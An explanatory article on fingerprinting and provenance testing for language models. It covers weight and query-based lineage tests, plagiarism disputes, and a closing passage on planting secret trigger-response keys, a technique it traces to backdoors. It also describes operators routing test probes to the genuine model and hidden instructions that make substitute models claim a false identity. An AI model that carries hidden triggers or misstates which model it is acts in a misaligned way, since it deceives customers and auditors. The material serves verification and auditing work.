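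In South Korea in January 2026, the head of Sionic AI accused Upstage of deriving Solar Open, a model Upstage had presented as trained from scratch, from GLM-4.5-Air, an open model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. The accusation relied on a very high cosine similarity between the two models' layer-normalisation weights. Upstage denied it and showed outsiders its training logs and intermediate checkpoints. Other developers found similarly high scores between models presumed unrelated, but the similarity mostly disappeared once they subtracted the weights' averages.

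The rebuttal invalidates the accusation's main evidence, but it can't by itself establish that Upstage started from random weights. The logs and checkpoints are relevant evidence for that. Normalisation weights are still useful for testing. Cisco includes them among its signals because fine-tuning hardly changes them, and their small deviations from the average can identify a parent, but a tester has to centre them and compare the result with control models.

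### Centred residual signatures

Thakur and Khoury found a subtler shared component in the products that cancel out reordering. In a modern language model, each part of a layer computes a correction and adds it to its input through a residual connection. For such a part in layer ℓ, the product of the outgoing and incoming matrices is a d × d matrix, M_ℓ = W_out W_in. After training, the diagonal of M_ℓ is unusually strong and mostly negative. This happens in every family of language models they checked, and in image and speech models, so it can't indicate ancestry. A test that used only the strength of the diagonal did slightly worse than random guessing.

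They therefore remove that component. The trace tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal entries, and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

R_ℓ = M_ℓ − (tr(M_ℓ)/d) I

Next they flatten R_ℓ into a list and scale it to length 1, which gives a signature φ_ℓ. The lineage score is the average, over all L layers, of the cosine between matching signatures:

score(A, B) = (1/L) Σ φ_ℓ(A) · φ_ℓ(B)

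On small models trained for the purpose, removing the diagonal component reduced the average similarity between unrelated models from 0.027 to 0.0015. On public models, Llama-2-7B scored 0.995 with its chat version, 0.996 with Vicuna, and 0.336 with Code Llama, which Meta had trained extensively on code. Seven separately trained models with the same dimensions, including OpenLLaMA, Baichuan and Yi, scored below 0.001.

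A tester judges two models related if their score exceeds the highest score among the control models. With n suitable controls, the chance that an unrelated model passes is at most 1/(n + 1). For seven controls that is 1 in 8, which seems weak when the scores are as far apart as 0.336 and 0.001, but the bound depends only on the ranking of the scores. To claim a false-positive rate of 1% this way, a tester would need 99 independent control models of the right shape. Nobody has trained that many, and two versions of OpenLLaMA may not be independent of each other.

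The method requires both models to have the same depth and width. It also gives the same score if the two models are swapped, so it can't show which one is the parent.

### Recovering the rotation: MDIR

Zhang and Goldstein's method, MDIR (Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction), in principle needs no control models. It works out the rotation and tests whether it could have arisen by chance, rather than building a quantity that ignores rotation.

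Let E and E′ be the embedding tables of the two models, limited to the tokens they share. If the second model descends from the first, then E′ = E Uᵀ + N, where U is a rotation or reordering of coordinates (often no change at all) and N is the effect of later training. The best estimate of U comes from the polar decomposition of E′ᵀE, which splits the matrix into a rotation and a stretch. The tester computes the singular value decomposition E′ᵀE = A S Bᵀ and takes Ũ = A Bᵀ as the estimate. A matching algorithm then finds the permutation P that best agrees with Ũ, as measured by the trace c = Tr(P Ũᵀ), which is at most n, the width of the model.

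For unrelated models, Ũ should be a completely random rotation. A random rotation reaches a trace of c or more with a probability of roughly exp(−c²/2). Because the algorithm has chosen the best of n! permutations, Zhang and Goldstein multiply by that number:

p ≤ n! · exp(−c²/2)

Researchers tried this on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-0.5B, whose embeddings have n = 896 dimensions. They replaced its tokenizer and embedding table, set the new table to zeros, and trained it along with the rest of the model. Since 896! is about e^5,199, the trace has to exceed about 102 before the bound on p falls below 1. After 1.6 billion tokens of training, the trace was 94.5, and the test did not detect the shared lineage. After 12 billion tokens, it was 325.9, which makes the exponent 5,199 − 325.9²/2 ≈ −47,900 and the bound on p about 10^−20,800. The inherited layers had caused the new embeddings to align with the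 original model's coordinates during training.

A number that small only rules out the hypothesis that the two models' coordinates are randomly oriented relative to each other. That hypothesis can be false because one model was copied from the other or because both started from the same random weights. Zhang and Goldstein trained four small models using two random seeds (numbers that determine a program's random choices) and two sets of text. Models with the same seed matched even when trained on different text, and models with different seeds didn't match even when trained on the same text. Zhang and Goldstein count a shared seed as a relationship, whereas Cisco's definition expressly excludes it. A positive MDIR result on two models that share only a seed would be correct by their definition and a false positive by Cisco's.

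Researchers also disagree somewhat about which disguises are possible. Zhang and Goldstein treat any rotation of the model's main coordinates as leaving its output unchanged. Thakur and Khoury point out that Llama and Mistral models multiply each coordinate by its own learned weight during normalisation, and an arbitrary rotation would scramble those weights. Reordering the coordinates remains possible, because the learned weights can be reordered with them.

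### The spread of attention weights, and the Pangu dispute

The accusation against Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE in July 2025 used a much cruder measure. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, writing as the "Honest AGI Community", reduce each attention matrix to a single number, its standard deviation:

σ_ℓ = std(M_ℓ)

For each of the four kinds of attention matrix, this gives a sequence with one value per layer. They normalise each sequence by subtracting its average and dividing by its spread, then correlate it with the corresponding sequence from the other model. If one model has more layers, they stretch the shorter sequence by interpolation. Reordering the weights within a matrix doesn't change its standard deviation, and the normalisation cancels the effect of multiplying all of a model's weights by a constant. They warn that the method may fail for models with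 fewer than a billion parameters.

Pangu Pro MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which has many alternative feed-forward blocks and uses a few of them for each token. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B is an ordinary model. Yoon and colleagues argued that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen2.5-14B into Pangu Pro MoE by keeping the attention weights, expanding the feed-forward part and continuing training. The 0.927 that set off the dispute is the average of four correlations: 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output. To check the method, they showed that the curves of Qwen1.5-MoE, which Alibaba had openly made by upcycling, still resembled those of its parent.

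Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", as quoted in The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The lab said it had developed and trained Pangu on Huawei's own Ascend chips. The accusers had also found a copyright notice from Alibaba's Qwen team in Huawei's published code, according to zhangxinyue (2025) on the news site TMTPost. Huawei acknowledged that some basic components drew on open-source code but said it had followed the licences, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The Decoder reports that the analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy survives.

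Huawei's answer about the code is a reasonable explanation for the copyright notice, since developers often reuse the code that runs a model without its weights. It doesn't explain the 0.927 correlation, but that correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Subtracting the average from each sequence removes a shared level but not a shared trend, so if the spread of attention weights tends to rise or fall with depth in most models, unrelated models will correlate. Pangu did stand out from the usual range of 0.3 to 0.7, but Yoon and colleagues compared only twelve models, and pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9. The statistic also compresses millions of weights into one number.

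The weights of both models were public, which allowed a stronger test. An upcycled model's attention matrices start as copies of its parent's. When Zhang and Goldstein applied MDIR to Qwen1.5-MoE and its documented parent, they obtained a p-value of 10^−361,049. However, they list Pangu Pro MoE among models "of unclear origin". There is a strong public suspicion about its lineage, which has been flatly denied.

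### Comparing activations instead of weights

Another option is to run both models on the same text and compare the numbers they produce inside, called activations. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *REEF*, feed 200 short texts to each model and record the activations at one layer. This gives a table X for the suspect and Y for the candidate parent, with one row per text. The tables may have different widths. REEF then computes K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. Each is a 200 by 200 grid of how similar every text is to every other as far as that model is concerned. The comparison of the two grids is centred kernel alignment (CKA):

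CKA = tr(KHLH) / √(tr(KHKH) · tr(LHLH))

The matrix H subtracts averages, for the same reason as in the numerical example. Reordering the columns of X leaves XXᵀ unchanged, so shuffling the coordinates has no effect. In tests by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, the average score was 0.96 for models known to come from Llama-2-7B and 0.24 for unrelated models.

The gap between derivatives and unrelated models can be much narrower. With Mistral-7B as the parent, Wang and colleagues measured 0.83 for the unrelated Yi-1.5-6B and 0.85 for a derivative of Mistral. Activations reflect what a model has learned about its input, and two good models may learn to group the same texts together.

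Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *FNF*, use a technique from brain imaging to compare models of different sizes. They find 64 groups of neurons in each model that become active together, then check whether the activity of a group in one model correlates over a text with that of a group in the other. Llama-2-7B and its chat version scored 0.95. The score is the largest of 64 × 64 = 4,096 correlations, and taking the maximum of so many raises it even for unrelated models, so this method also needs controls. It also matches different sizes within the Qwen family. This is a drawback for tracing descent, because sizes that a company trained separately share no weights, though Liu and colleagues present it as an advantage.

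### Traces of the random start

If traces of a model's random initial values survive training, they may settle some disputes about whether a company trained it from scratch. In *SeedPrints*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for such traces in a model's output. They gave an untrained model 10,000 sequences of random tokens. Its predictions were spread unevenly over the vocabulary, with about 20% of the tokens accounting for the predictions on 80% of the inputs. Which tokens the model favoured depended on the seed used to generate its initial values.

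Training overwrites most of this bias. To find what remains, Tong and colleagues feed random inputs to both models and pick out the output positions with the lowest average scores in each. For every position in both sets, they check whether inputs that score high in one model also tend to score high in the other. The correlations average around 0.006, about as large as the chance variation in a single position, so they are detectable only because they are consistent across many positions. Comparing each of four models with its untrained version gave p-values between about 0.007 and 10^−10. Pairs with different seeds gave 0.2 to 0.7, as chance would predict.

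In *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (Unemployment Labs, November 2026), Will DePue recovers traces of the initial values from published weights, then searches for the seed and hardware layout that reproduce them. Even a faint trace is enough because there are so many weights. Across 100 million weights, a correlation of 0.001 would be ten standard deviations above chance. The search covered about 6 trillion combinations, so the best accidental match should reach about 8 standard deviations. The weakest individual test in the report reached 20. The method's results matched the developer's disclosure in all 24 cases where the hardware had been disclosed.

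The report is about export controls, but some of its findings concern lineage. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as Kimi K3, so it may be K3 with further training. Kimi K2.7-Code consists mostly of older weights that started on NVIDIA's Hopper chips, plus a small part that matches the newer Blackwell generation. This pattern appears when a developer adds new components to an existing base.

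If the suspect's weights carry traces of a random start that the candidate parent does not share, they almost certainly did not come from that parent, which supports a claim of training from scratch. This conclusion applies only to the matrices that the tester examined, as K2.7-Code illustrates. If both models trace back to the same start, the claim is weaker, because most likely one descends from the other or both descend from a common ancestor. The match could also be a coincidence, since developers often leave the seed at a default such as 42, and two teams that run the same public code on the same hardware may begin with identical weights. Ordinary cosine similarity can help separate shared descent from coincidence, because a fine-tuned copy should stay close to its parent, whereas two full training runs from one start have much more opportunity to drift apart.

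Finding no trace proves little, since long training or later modification may have obscured it. A match identifies where the developer created the weights, which is not necessarily where the training took place. A verified random start does not rule out distillation. Thakur and Khoury's student models started from fresh weights and scored about 0.002 against their teachers, no higher than unrelated models.

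## Testing a model that can only be queried

When a suspect model is available only through a commercial service, the tester can't compare weights and has to compare answers. Fine-tuning usually leaves much of the parent's behaviour intact, so a derivative should answer like its parent more often than an unrelated model does. It is hard to know how much agreement to expect between unrelated models, because most large models learn from similar text. Nearly all of them, for example, will finish "The capital of France is" with "Paris".

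### Counting matching next words

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, measure the coincidental agreement with control models. Their test works as follows:

1. Collect T prompts, each the beginning of a sentence that could continue in many ways. Nikolić and colleagues had five language models write fragments of 5 to 20 words, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile". They avoided openings like "To be or not to", which almost any model continues in the same way.
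2. Send every prompt to the suspect, the candidate parent and the control models, and record only the first token of each answer. If the service picks tokens at random, send the prompt several times and keep the commonest token.
3. Compute μ, the share of prompts on which the suspect and the candidate parent give the same token. Compute the same share, μᵢ, for the suspect and each control i.
4. For each control, use a z-test to check whether μ exceeds μᵢ by more than the luck of the prompt sample would explain.
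5. Adjust for the number of controls, and call the suspect a derivative only if the candidate beats every one of them.

The z-test divides the gap between two percentages by the amount that such a gap typically varies from sample to sample. With p as the average of μ and μᵢ, the usual formula is:

z = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2p(1 − p)/T)

In an invented example, a tester sends 1,000 prompts, and the suspect agrees with the candidate parent on 46% of them and with the closest of ten controls on 38%. Then p is 0.42, the denominator is about 0.022, and z is 0.08/0.022 ≈ 3.6. If the suspect were equally close to both models, a gap this large would occur in about 1 sample in 7,000 (a p-value of roughly 0.00015).

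The tester now has ten p-values, one per control. The Holm-Bonferroni method sorts them from smallest to largest and gives each its own limit. The smallest must be no more than 0.05/10 = 0.005, the next no more than 0.05/9, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. In the example the closest control has the largest p-value, and 0.00015 is below even the strictest limit, so the candidate beats all ten. (The method guards against one lucky success among many comparisons. Since the candidate has to win every comparison here, it makes the test a little stricter than necessary.)

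If the closest control had instead agreed with the suspect on 44% of the prompts, z would be only 0.9 and the test would fail. With 10,000 prompts and the same percentages, z would be 2.8 and the test would succeed. More prompts let the test detect smaller gaps, but a gap of two points may come from similar training text rather than descent.

If the tester has no particular parent in mind, they first find which candidate or control model is closest to the suspect. If it is a control, the test stops with a negative result. Otherwise, the tester compares that candidate with all the other models in the same way.

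### How well the agreement test did

Nikolić and colleagues tested this harder version on two benchmarks with more than 600 Hugging Face models in total. One had 10 well-known base models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, plus 100 derivatives. The other had 57 smaller base models, 383 known parent-and-child pairs and 148 models with no known relatives. They report precision, the share of positive verdicts that are correct, and recall, another name for the true-positive rate.

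| Prompts | Precision, larger models | Recall, larger models | Precision, smaller models | Recall, smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| 2,000 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

With 3,000 prompts, precision was 90–95% and recall 80–90%. Using more prompts raises recall but lowers precision, for the reason in the invented example. Recall is also limited because the test can find the true parent only if it is the model most similar to the suspect, which was true in 93% of cases in one benchmark and 89% in the other.

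Choosing prompts carefully reduces the number of queries the test needs. For each prompt in the test, Nikolić and colleagues drew 64 and kept the one on which the candidate parents and controls disagreed most. Two sizes of GPT-2 agreed on 64% of random prompts but only 16% of the selected ones. About 500 selected prompts were as effective as 3,000 random ones, but selecting prompts this way removes the test's formal statistical guarantee.

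These results depend on conditions that may not hold in a dispute. The largest model had about 4 billion parameters, far fewer than most commercial models. Nobody in the experiments was trying to hide a model's descent. Some of the lineages used to score the results came from Hugging Face's declared records, and for the smaller models also from names, descriptions and similar weights, so a few of the apparent errors may be mistakes in those lineages.

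The choice of controls matters most. When Nikolić and colleagues picked only four controls at random, precision fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones. The smaller models included some specialised in medicine or programming. Two unrelated programming models will agree with each other much more than either agrees with a general model, so a tester who uses only general models as controls will mistake a shared speciality for descent.

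Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found a case where even ten controls were not enough. EleutherAI trained Pythia-1.4B on a large collection of text called the Pile, and separately trained another model of the same size on the Pile with duplicates removed. Neither model descends from the other, but they gave the same next token on 79.8% of prompts taken from the Pile. A real fine-tune of Pythia-1.4B agreed with its parent on only 77.1%.

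The ten controls, which came from Nikolić and colleagues' benchmark, agreed with Pythia-1.4B on 49% to 65% of the prompts. The test therefore classifies the two separate models as related, with a p-value of about 0.00001. That p-value is correct for testing whether the suspect is closer to the candidate than to these controls, but it isn't the probability that an unrelated model would pass. Adding another model trained on the Pile to the controls might have prevented the mistake, but a tester often doesn't know what text a commercial model was trained on.

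### Using the order of the training data

Kuditipudi and colleagues propose a test that avoids this problem with shared training text. Developers normally shuffle the training data into a random order for each run, and a model retains passages from late in training slightly better than those from early on. If a suspect model also assigns slightly higher probabilities to passages that came late in the base model's training, it probably inherited this pattern from the base model.

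The test needs the developer's record of which passages the base model saw and when:

1. Take a random sample of passages x₁, x₂, … from the record, with their positions t₁, t₂, … in the training order.
2. Get the probability that the suspect model, μ_β, gives to each passage.
3. Divide it by the probability from a reference model, μ₀, known to be independent of the training run. Some passages are easy for any model to predict, and this step removes much of that variation.
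4. Compute the Spearman correlation ρ, which measures whether two lists rank their items in the same order:

φ = ρ( log[μ_β(xᵢ)/μ₀(xᵢ)], tᵢ )

Suppose a suspect ranks ten passages in exactly the order the base model saw them. There are 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders. If the developer shuffled the passages and the suspect is unrelated to that run, each order is equally likely, so the chance of a perfect match is 1 in 3.6 million. This calculation needs no control models and no assumption about how similar unrelated models usually are, so the p-value is the actual false-positive rate, unlike in the agreement test.

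In practice, correlations are small, between 0.001 and 0.1 for the base models themselves, so the test needs many passages. Over a million passages, a correlation of 0.01 is ten standard deviations from zero.

The test separates the two Pythia models that the agreement test confused. Pythia-1.4B has a p-value of about 10^−23 against its own training order and 0.15 against the other model's. Kuditipudi and colleagues then tested 41 fine-tunes, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, of Pythia and of OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The p-value was at most 10^−8 in all but six cases. Three of the weakest results came from small Pythia derivatives that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text.

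The test also revealed an error in a provenance record. Researchers often use Pythia-2.8B-deduped to study how models change during training, and according to its documentation, it was trained on the deduplicated version of the Pile. Testing the model against that version's training order gave a p-value of 0.91, while testing it against the original Pile's order gave about 10^−60, so the published model is almost certainly mislabelled.

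A small p-value links the suspect model to a training order and usually, but not always, to a single set of weights. EleutherAI trained several sizes of Pythia separately on the same data in the same order. All four sizes tested match that order, with p-values from 10^−23 to 10^−184, though none descends from another. This ambiguity doesn't arise if the developer used the order for only one run.

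The larger obstacle is that usually only the developer has the record. Companies can run the test privately, but may not want to reveal their training data for commercial or copyright reasons. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the order of only part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles. An outsider would still need to know that the developer recorded the order before seeing the suspect model. Otherwise, a dishonest developer could sort the passages by the suspect model's own probabilities and produce a perfect correlation. Publishing a hash of the record at the time of training would rule that out.

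Many services return text without probabilities. A tester can still send the first 16 tokens of a passage and check whether the model continues with the right token. With one attempt per passage and 3 million passages, the p-value for OLMo-7B was 0.00016, and with four attempts it was below 10^−6. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimate that a typical test would cost about $180 at the May 2025 prices of GPT-4.1 mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper models.

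A variant of the test works on text that someone else has already generated. The developer repeats the last few per cent of the training run several times with the data reshuffled, then checks whether the text is more probable under the original model than under the repeats. For a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, 640 tokens of text gave a median p-value of about 0.001, but the results varied widely. In experiments with very small models, the variant stopped working once fine-tuning had used about 1% as much data as the original training run.

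### Prompts optimised to expose one model

Random prompts are inefficient because most don't distinguish the parent from other models. A tester who has the parent's weights, such as the developer of a base model, can search for prompts that do.

*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called LLMPrint. The researchers start with an instruction to output a random word. They pick two tokens at random, w₊ and w₋, and add a string of tokens to the instruction to make the base model slightly more likely to output w₊ than w₋. There is no particular reason to expect the same bias in an unrelated model. They repeat this for many pairs of tokens.

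Let z₊ and z₋ be the base model's raw scores for the two tokens, and let d = z₊ − z₋. The search looks for the added string that minimises:

−log σ(d) + α|d| + β · max(0, log Σ e^(z_k) − z₊)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability, and the sum covers all the other tokens in the vocabulary. The first term rewards a preference for w₊, and the second penalises a strong one. When α is below one half, these two terms balance where w₊ is (1 − α)/α times as likely as w₋, or about 2.3 times for α = 0.3. The small margin makes the preference specific to the base model. The third term keeps the other tokens from becoming much more likely than both candidates, since a preference between two tokens that the model almost never produces would be hard to observe after fine-tuning.

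The search changes one token of the added string at a time, using the base model's gradients to find a replacement that lowers the total. To test a suspect model, Hu and colleagues send it the finished prompts and count how many of the preferences it shares. If the service gives token probabilities, they can read the preferences directly. Otherwise, they estimate them by sending each prompt many times. They set the threshold using models known not to descend from the base.

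The LLMPrint paper reports high true-positive rates and near-zero false-positive rates in tests on five base models, 463 fine-tuned derivatives and 230 quantised ones. Most of the derivatives that LLMPrint missed had lost a lot of general ability. Such misses matter less when checking a working commercial product than when counting every model on a public site.

### Shared wrong answers

*Stemma*, the method of Zhang and colleagues, looks for multiple-choice questions that the parent model answers in an unusual way and checks whether the suspect gives the same answers. The name comes from the study of manuscripts, in which scholars work out which copy came from which by looking at inherited variants.

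Suppose the options for a question are copper, zinc, iron and tin, the right answer is copper, and the parent chooses zinc. Stemma asks the question four times, rotating the options so that zinc appears once under each letter. This guards against models that favour a letter, such as always choosing A. It keeps the question if the parent passes these checks:

- It chooses zinc consistently across the four rotations.
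- It prefers zinc to the next-best option by a wide margin, so that a little fine-tuning is unlikely to change its choice.
- Few unrelated models choose zinc.

Questions that the parent gets right aren't useful, because many unrelated models get them right too. The score is the share of question-and-rotation pairs on which the suspect gives the parent's answer. With 40 questions and four rotations, there are 160 pairs. An answer the software can't interpret counts as a mismatch.

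The selection of questions makes a large difference. Zhang and colleagues compared Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B with its own instruction-following version and with Qwen3-1.7B, an unrelated model from the same company. On 40 random questions, the instruction-following version matched the parent's choice on 32, while Qwen3-1.7B matched it on 21. On 40 selected questions, the counts were 39 and 10.

On 770 pairs drawn from 56 public checkpoints, Stemma had an AUC of 0.967 and detected 87.8% of the derivatives at a threshold that allowed 1% false positives. On a further 1,260 pairs, covering 91 deployed instances with varied settings, its AUC was 0.995 and its detection rate was 93.5%. Zhang and colleagues assume that the operator doesn't recognise the questions or alter the answers to them.

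LLMPrint uses prompts where the base model has almost no preference between outputs, while Stemma uses questions where it strongly prefers an unusual wrong answer. Strong preferences should survive fine-tuning better, but Stemma relies on its background models to show that a wrong answer is unusual. If an unrelated model learned the same mistake from the same web page, and none of the background models did, the question will wrongly count as evidence that the unrelated model descends from the base model.

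### What fixed prompts can recognise

Optimising prompts requires the parent model's weights or internal scores. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) instead uses the same 250 prompts for every model, mostly about facts in subjects such as geography, science and code. For each prompt, it lists a model's most likely next tokens, normally the top 20. It then compares two models' lists by Jaccard overlap, which is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on either. If two lists of five share three tokens, they contain seven different tokens in total, and the overlap is 3/7 ≈ 0.43. The final score is the average over all the prompts.

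Most of Wu and colleagues' results use lists computed from a late layer of the model, which requires access to the weights. With only the top five output tokens, which some services provide, the AUC for telling whether two models belong to the same lineage group was 0.87, compared with 0.90 for the full output lists.

They compared 32 open models and also computed scores corrected for tokens that two models share regardless of the prompt.

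| Relationship | Average overlap | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Trained separately on identical data | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Distilled model and the base it started from | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Same lineage group, different size | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Same developer, next generation | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| No documented relationship | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Models that learned from the same text but share no weights scored higher than real parent-child pairs. However, the top two rows contain only three pairs each, and the children in the second row had been heavily retrained on answers from DeepSeek's R1, whereas an ordinary instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, scored 0.81 with its base. Still, shared data has a strong effect. RWKV-4 has different developers from the Pythia models and a quite different architecture, but it learned from the same text, the Pile, and resembles them as closely as they resemble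 one another.

Wu and colleagues then tried to find the parents of five models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, ranking 33 candidates for each. The documented base ranked first only for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the model whose two ancestors caused difficulty for Cisco's definition. There the method picked Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while a guess based on tokenizer and size would have picked the wrong model. For the other four, a close relative ranked first and the documented base second. When they removed the true base from the list, a relative still ranked first, so a first-place ranking doesn't show that the parent was among the candidates.

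*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) found that similar LoRA variants can be difficult to distinguish by their output. Models were also much harder to identify on tasks such as rewriting a given text, where they have little freedom in what to produce. Open-ended prompts are therefore better for testing than requests to edit or summarise.

Another recent approach compares how two models' answers change rather than the answers themselves. The tester makes the same small edits to a set of prompts for both models and records how each model's responses shift. *SetPrint* (2026) compares the pattern of changes within each model and also pairs the changes that the same edit caused in both. The method needs no training or access to the weights.

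### How an earlier conversation changes the answers

All these tests rely on a model behaving much the same wherever the tester queries it. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail badly in long conversations. Tian considers a reseller that sells access to an expensive model but secretly uses a cheap one for part of the work. Language model services usually receive the whole conversation again with every new message, so later messages cost more. In Tian's eight-turn conversations, the last four turns accounted for 79% of the input. Switching models after the fourth turn would save the reseller 52–61% of the bill.

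Tian trained software to recognise which model had written a text, then applied it to the fifth reply in a conversation. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had written the whole conversation, the software correctly ruled out Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the author in 97% of cases. When Claude had written the first four turns and DeepSeek took over, the figure fell to 72%. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model from the same company, it fell from 87% to 54%. The threshold in these tests allowed roughly 5% false positives.

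The second model was imitating the first one's style. When Tian had another model paraphrase the earlier turns, much of the effect disappeared. When the original style was replaced with a third model's, the replies moved towards that model. The imitation lasted for at least six turns and involved little direct copying.

A tester can avoid this by asking questions that don't depend on style, such as requests for a random number or a coin flip. These questions caught every substitute, before and after the switch. But long conversations also change a model's answers to such questions, so the tester may accuse an honest provider. Google's Gemma-3-27B chose 3 as its random digit 94% of the time in a fresh conversation, but after a long one it chose 7 in 77% of cases. A tester with reference answers only from fresh conversations would have flagged the genuine Gemma every time and the genuine Claude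 Sonnet 28% of the time. MET, one of the query-based methods in Shao and colleagues' benchmark, wrongly rejected each of the nine honest models that Tian tried in at least 55% of repetitions.

Tian's remedy, called LINEUP, is to give the reference model the same conversation. At each turn under examination, the tester sends the full history to the official version of the claimed model m times. A scoring function rates how much each answer, including the suspect reply, looks like the claimed model. Let r be the number of official answers that score lower than the suspect reply, and V a random number between 0 and 1. Without ties, the result is:

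u = (r + V) / (m + 1)

If the reply came from the claimed model under the same settings, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so u is an exact p-value. This holds for any scoring function, though a poor one will catch fewer substitutes. A single turn is weak evidence, because with four official answers, even a substitute whose reply always ranked last would give a u below 0.05 only a quarter of the time.

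The tester therefore combines several turns by adding up −2 log u. If u is 0.1 at each of four turns, the total is 18.4, above the limit of 15.5 for a 5% false-positive rate, and the combined p-value is about 0.02. Tian's test on two closed commercial models had a false-positive rate of 5.6% and detected 81% of the substitutions with four turns. For Claude Sonnet, the 16 reference calls cost about $0.45.

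LINEUP checks whether two models are the same, so a fine-tuned derivative would rightly fail it. A test for descent can still borrow its idea of querying models under matching conditions. The tester should put probes in a new conversation where possible, and otherwise give the parent and the controls the same conversation history as the suspect model. The operator's standing instructions are harder to match because the tester usually can't see them.

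### Checking which model answered

A query test gives evidence about whatever produced the answers at the time. An operator can update a model without changing its name, send difficult requests to another model, or use a cheaper one when demand is high. A lineage test on Monday may therefore give no evidence about the model a customer uses on Friday.

Dellinger traces the accusations against DeepSeek and Moonshot AI to a 154-page report by Anthropic. If either company did forward some prompts to Claude, a tester who queried its service could get answers from a model unrelated to the weights the company publishes. Kimi's downloadable weights and online service would then need separate tests.

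Asking a model for its name does not reliably identify it. In Tian's experiments, DeepSeek identified itself as ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations. When the operator added a hidden instruction, every substitute model claimed to be the one the customer had paid for.

A dishonest operator could also detect test questions and send them to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. Tian built a simple classifier that recognised 98% of several kinds of probe, including coin flips and identity questions, while misclassifying 1% of real user requests. LINEUP avoids this problem because it examines replies to ordinary messages. Factual fill-in-the-blank questions are also hard to recognise.

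For an open model, the tester can download the declared checkpoint, run it with the same settings and compare its answers with those of the service. For a closed model, the tester may be able to get the comparison answers through official access. In both cases it makes sense to spread the queries over several days, mix them with ordinary requests and keep the complete prompts, answers and dates. If an inherited claim depends on the result, the tester also has to query the service with the account type and from the region its customers use, since the operator may serve other accounts or regions differently.

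### The accusation against Agentaus 1

In November 2026 the Australian company Trellis Data launched Agentaus 1, a language model for businesses and governments. According to Telecompaper's *Trellis Data launches 220-billion-parameter sovereign AI model in Australia*, the company described the model as developed in Australia and about 50% larger than its predecessor. The company also claimed that the model ranked 43rd globally among foundational models, but did not name the benchmark.

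On the day of the launch, people on social media accused the company of relabelling a Chinese model. One of them had run Agentaus through a public fingerprint service three times, and each time the service matched it to DeepSeek V4 Flash-0731. This account comes from *中国一开源，全球都自研* (2026), a scornful article by the Chinese technology outlet 快科技 that treats the three matches as proof. The article reports that the company's founder had not answered the accusation, and Trellis Data appears to have published no reply since.

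Three matches on one service are much weaker evidence than they may seem. Repeating a test reduces the effect of random variation in the answers, but a service that confuses two similar models will usually do so every time. The article doesn't report a false-positive rate, scores for control models, or how close the second-best match was. If the service just finds the nearest entry in a catalogue, it will return a match even when the true parent is missing.

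*DeepSeek V4 Flash Behavioral Fingerprint*, a page from a different provider, shows what such an entry can contain. It summarises 437 one-word answers to 15 kinds of question. Asked for a random number from 1 to 100, DeepSeek V4 Flash chose 47 in 15 of 29 answers. It gave blue as its favourite colour and answered heads in 59% of coin flips. The preference for 47 could help to distinguish models, but blue is a popular choice and probably distinguishes few of them. Tian's results are also a reason for caution, because such answers can change with the conversation or the operator's instructions.

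Even a correct match would have several possible explanations. Trellis Data might have fine-tuned DeepSeek's weights, which would make Agentaus a derivative, or run them unchanged, which would make it an exact copy. Its service might have passed requests to a copy of DeepSeek hosted elsewhere, which would conflict with the company's promise to keep data in Australia. Trellis Data might also have trained a different model on DeepSeek's answers, in which case Agentaus would contain no DeepSeek weights.

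Using DeepSeek's model would be legal, because DeepSeek released the weights of V4 Flash 0731 under the permissive MIT licence, according to noze's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*. The dispute is only about the claim of Australian development. The public weights also allow a much better test. An outsider could use them to select Stemma questions, then compare Agentaus with DeepSeek V4 Flash, its earlier version and a good set of controls, including models trained on DeepSeek's output. Trellis Data could settle the matter faster by letting an independent tester compare the two sets of weights.

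## Planting secret keys in a base model before release

Outsiders who want to know whether Agentaus 1 came from DeepSeek V4 Flash have to rely on behaviors that DeepSeek's model happened to pick up in training. Before release, a developer can add a behavior that no unrelated model should share by training the model to give set responses to secret prompts. These pairs of prompts and responses are called embedded keys. The technique comes from attackers, who plant similar triggers, called backdoors, to control a model's output.

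### From writing the prompts to counting matches

1. Write the prompts, either as strings of random tokens or as natural sentences.
2. Assign each prompt a response that an unrelated model is unlikely to give.
3. Fine-tune the model on these pairs, mixed with ordinary prompts and the model's original answers to them, so that its behaviour changes as little as possible elsewhere.
4. Run the usual benchmarks and compare the scores with those from before step 3.
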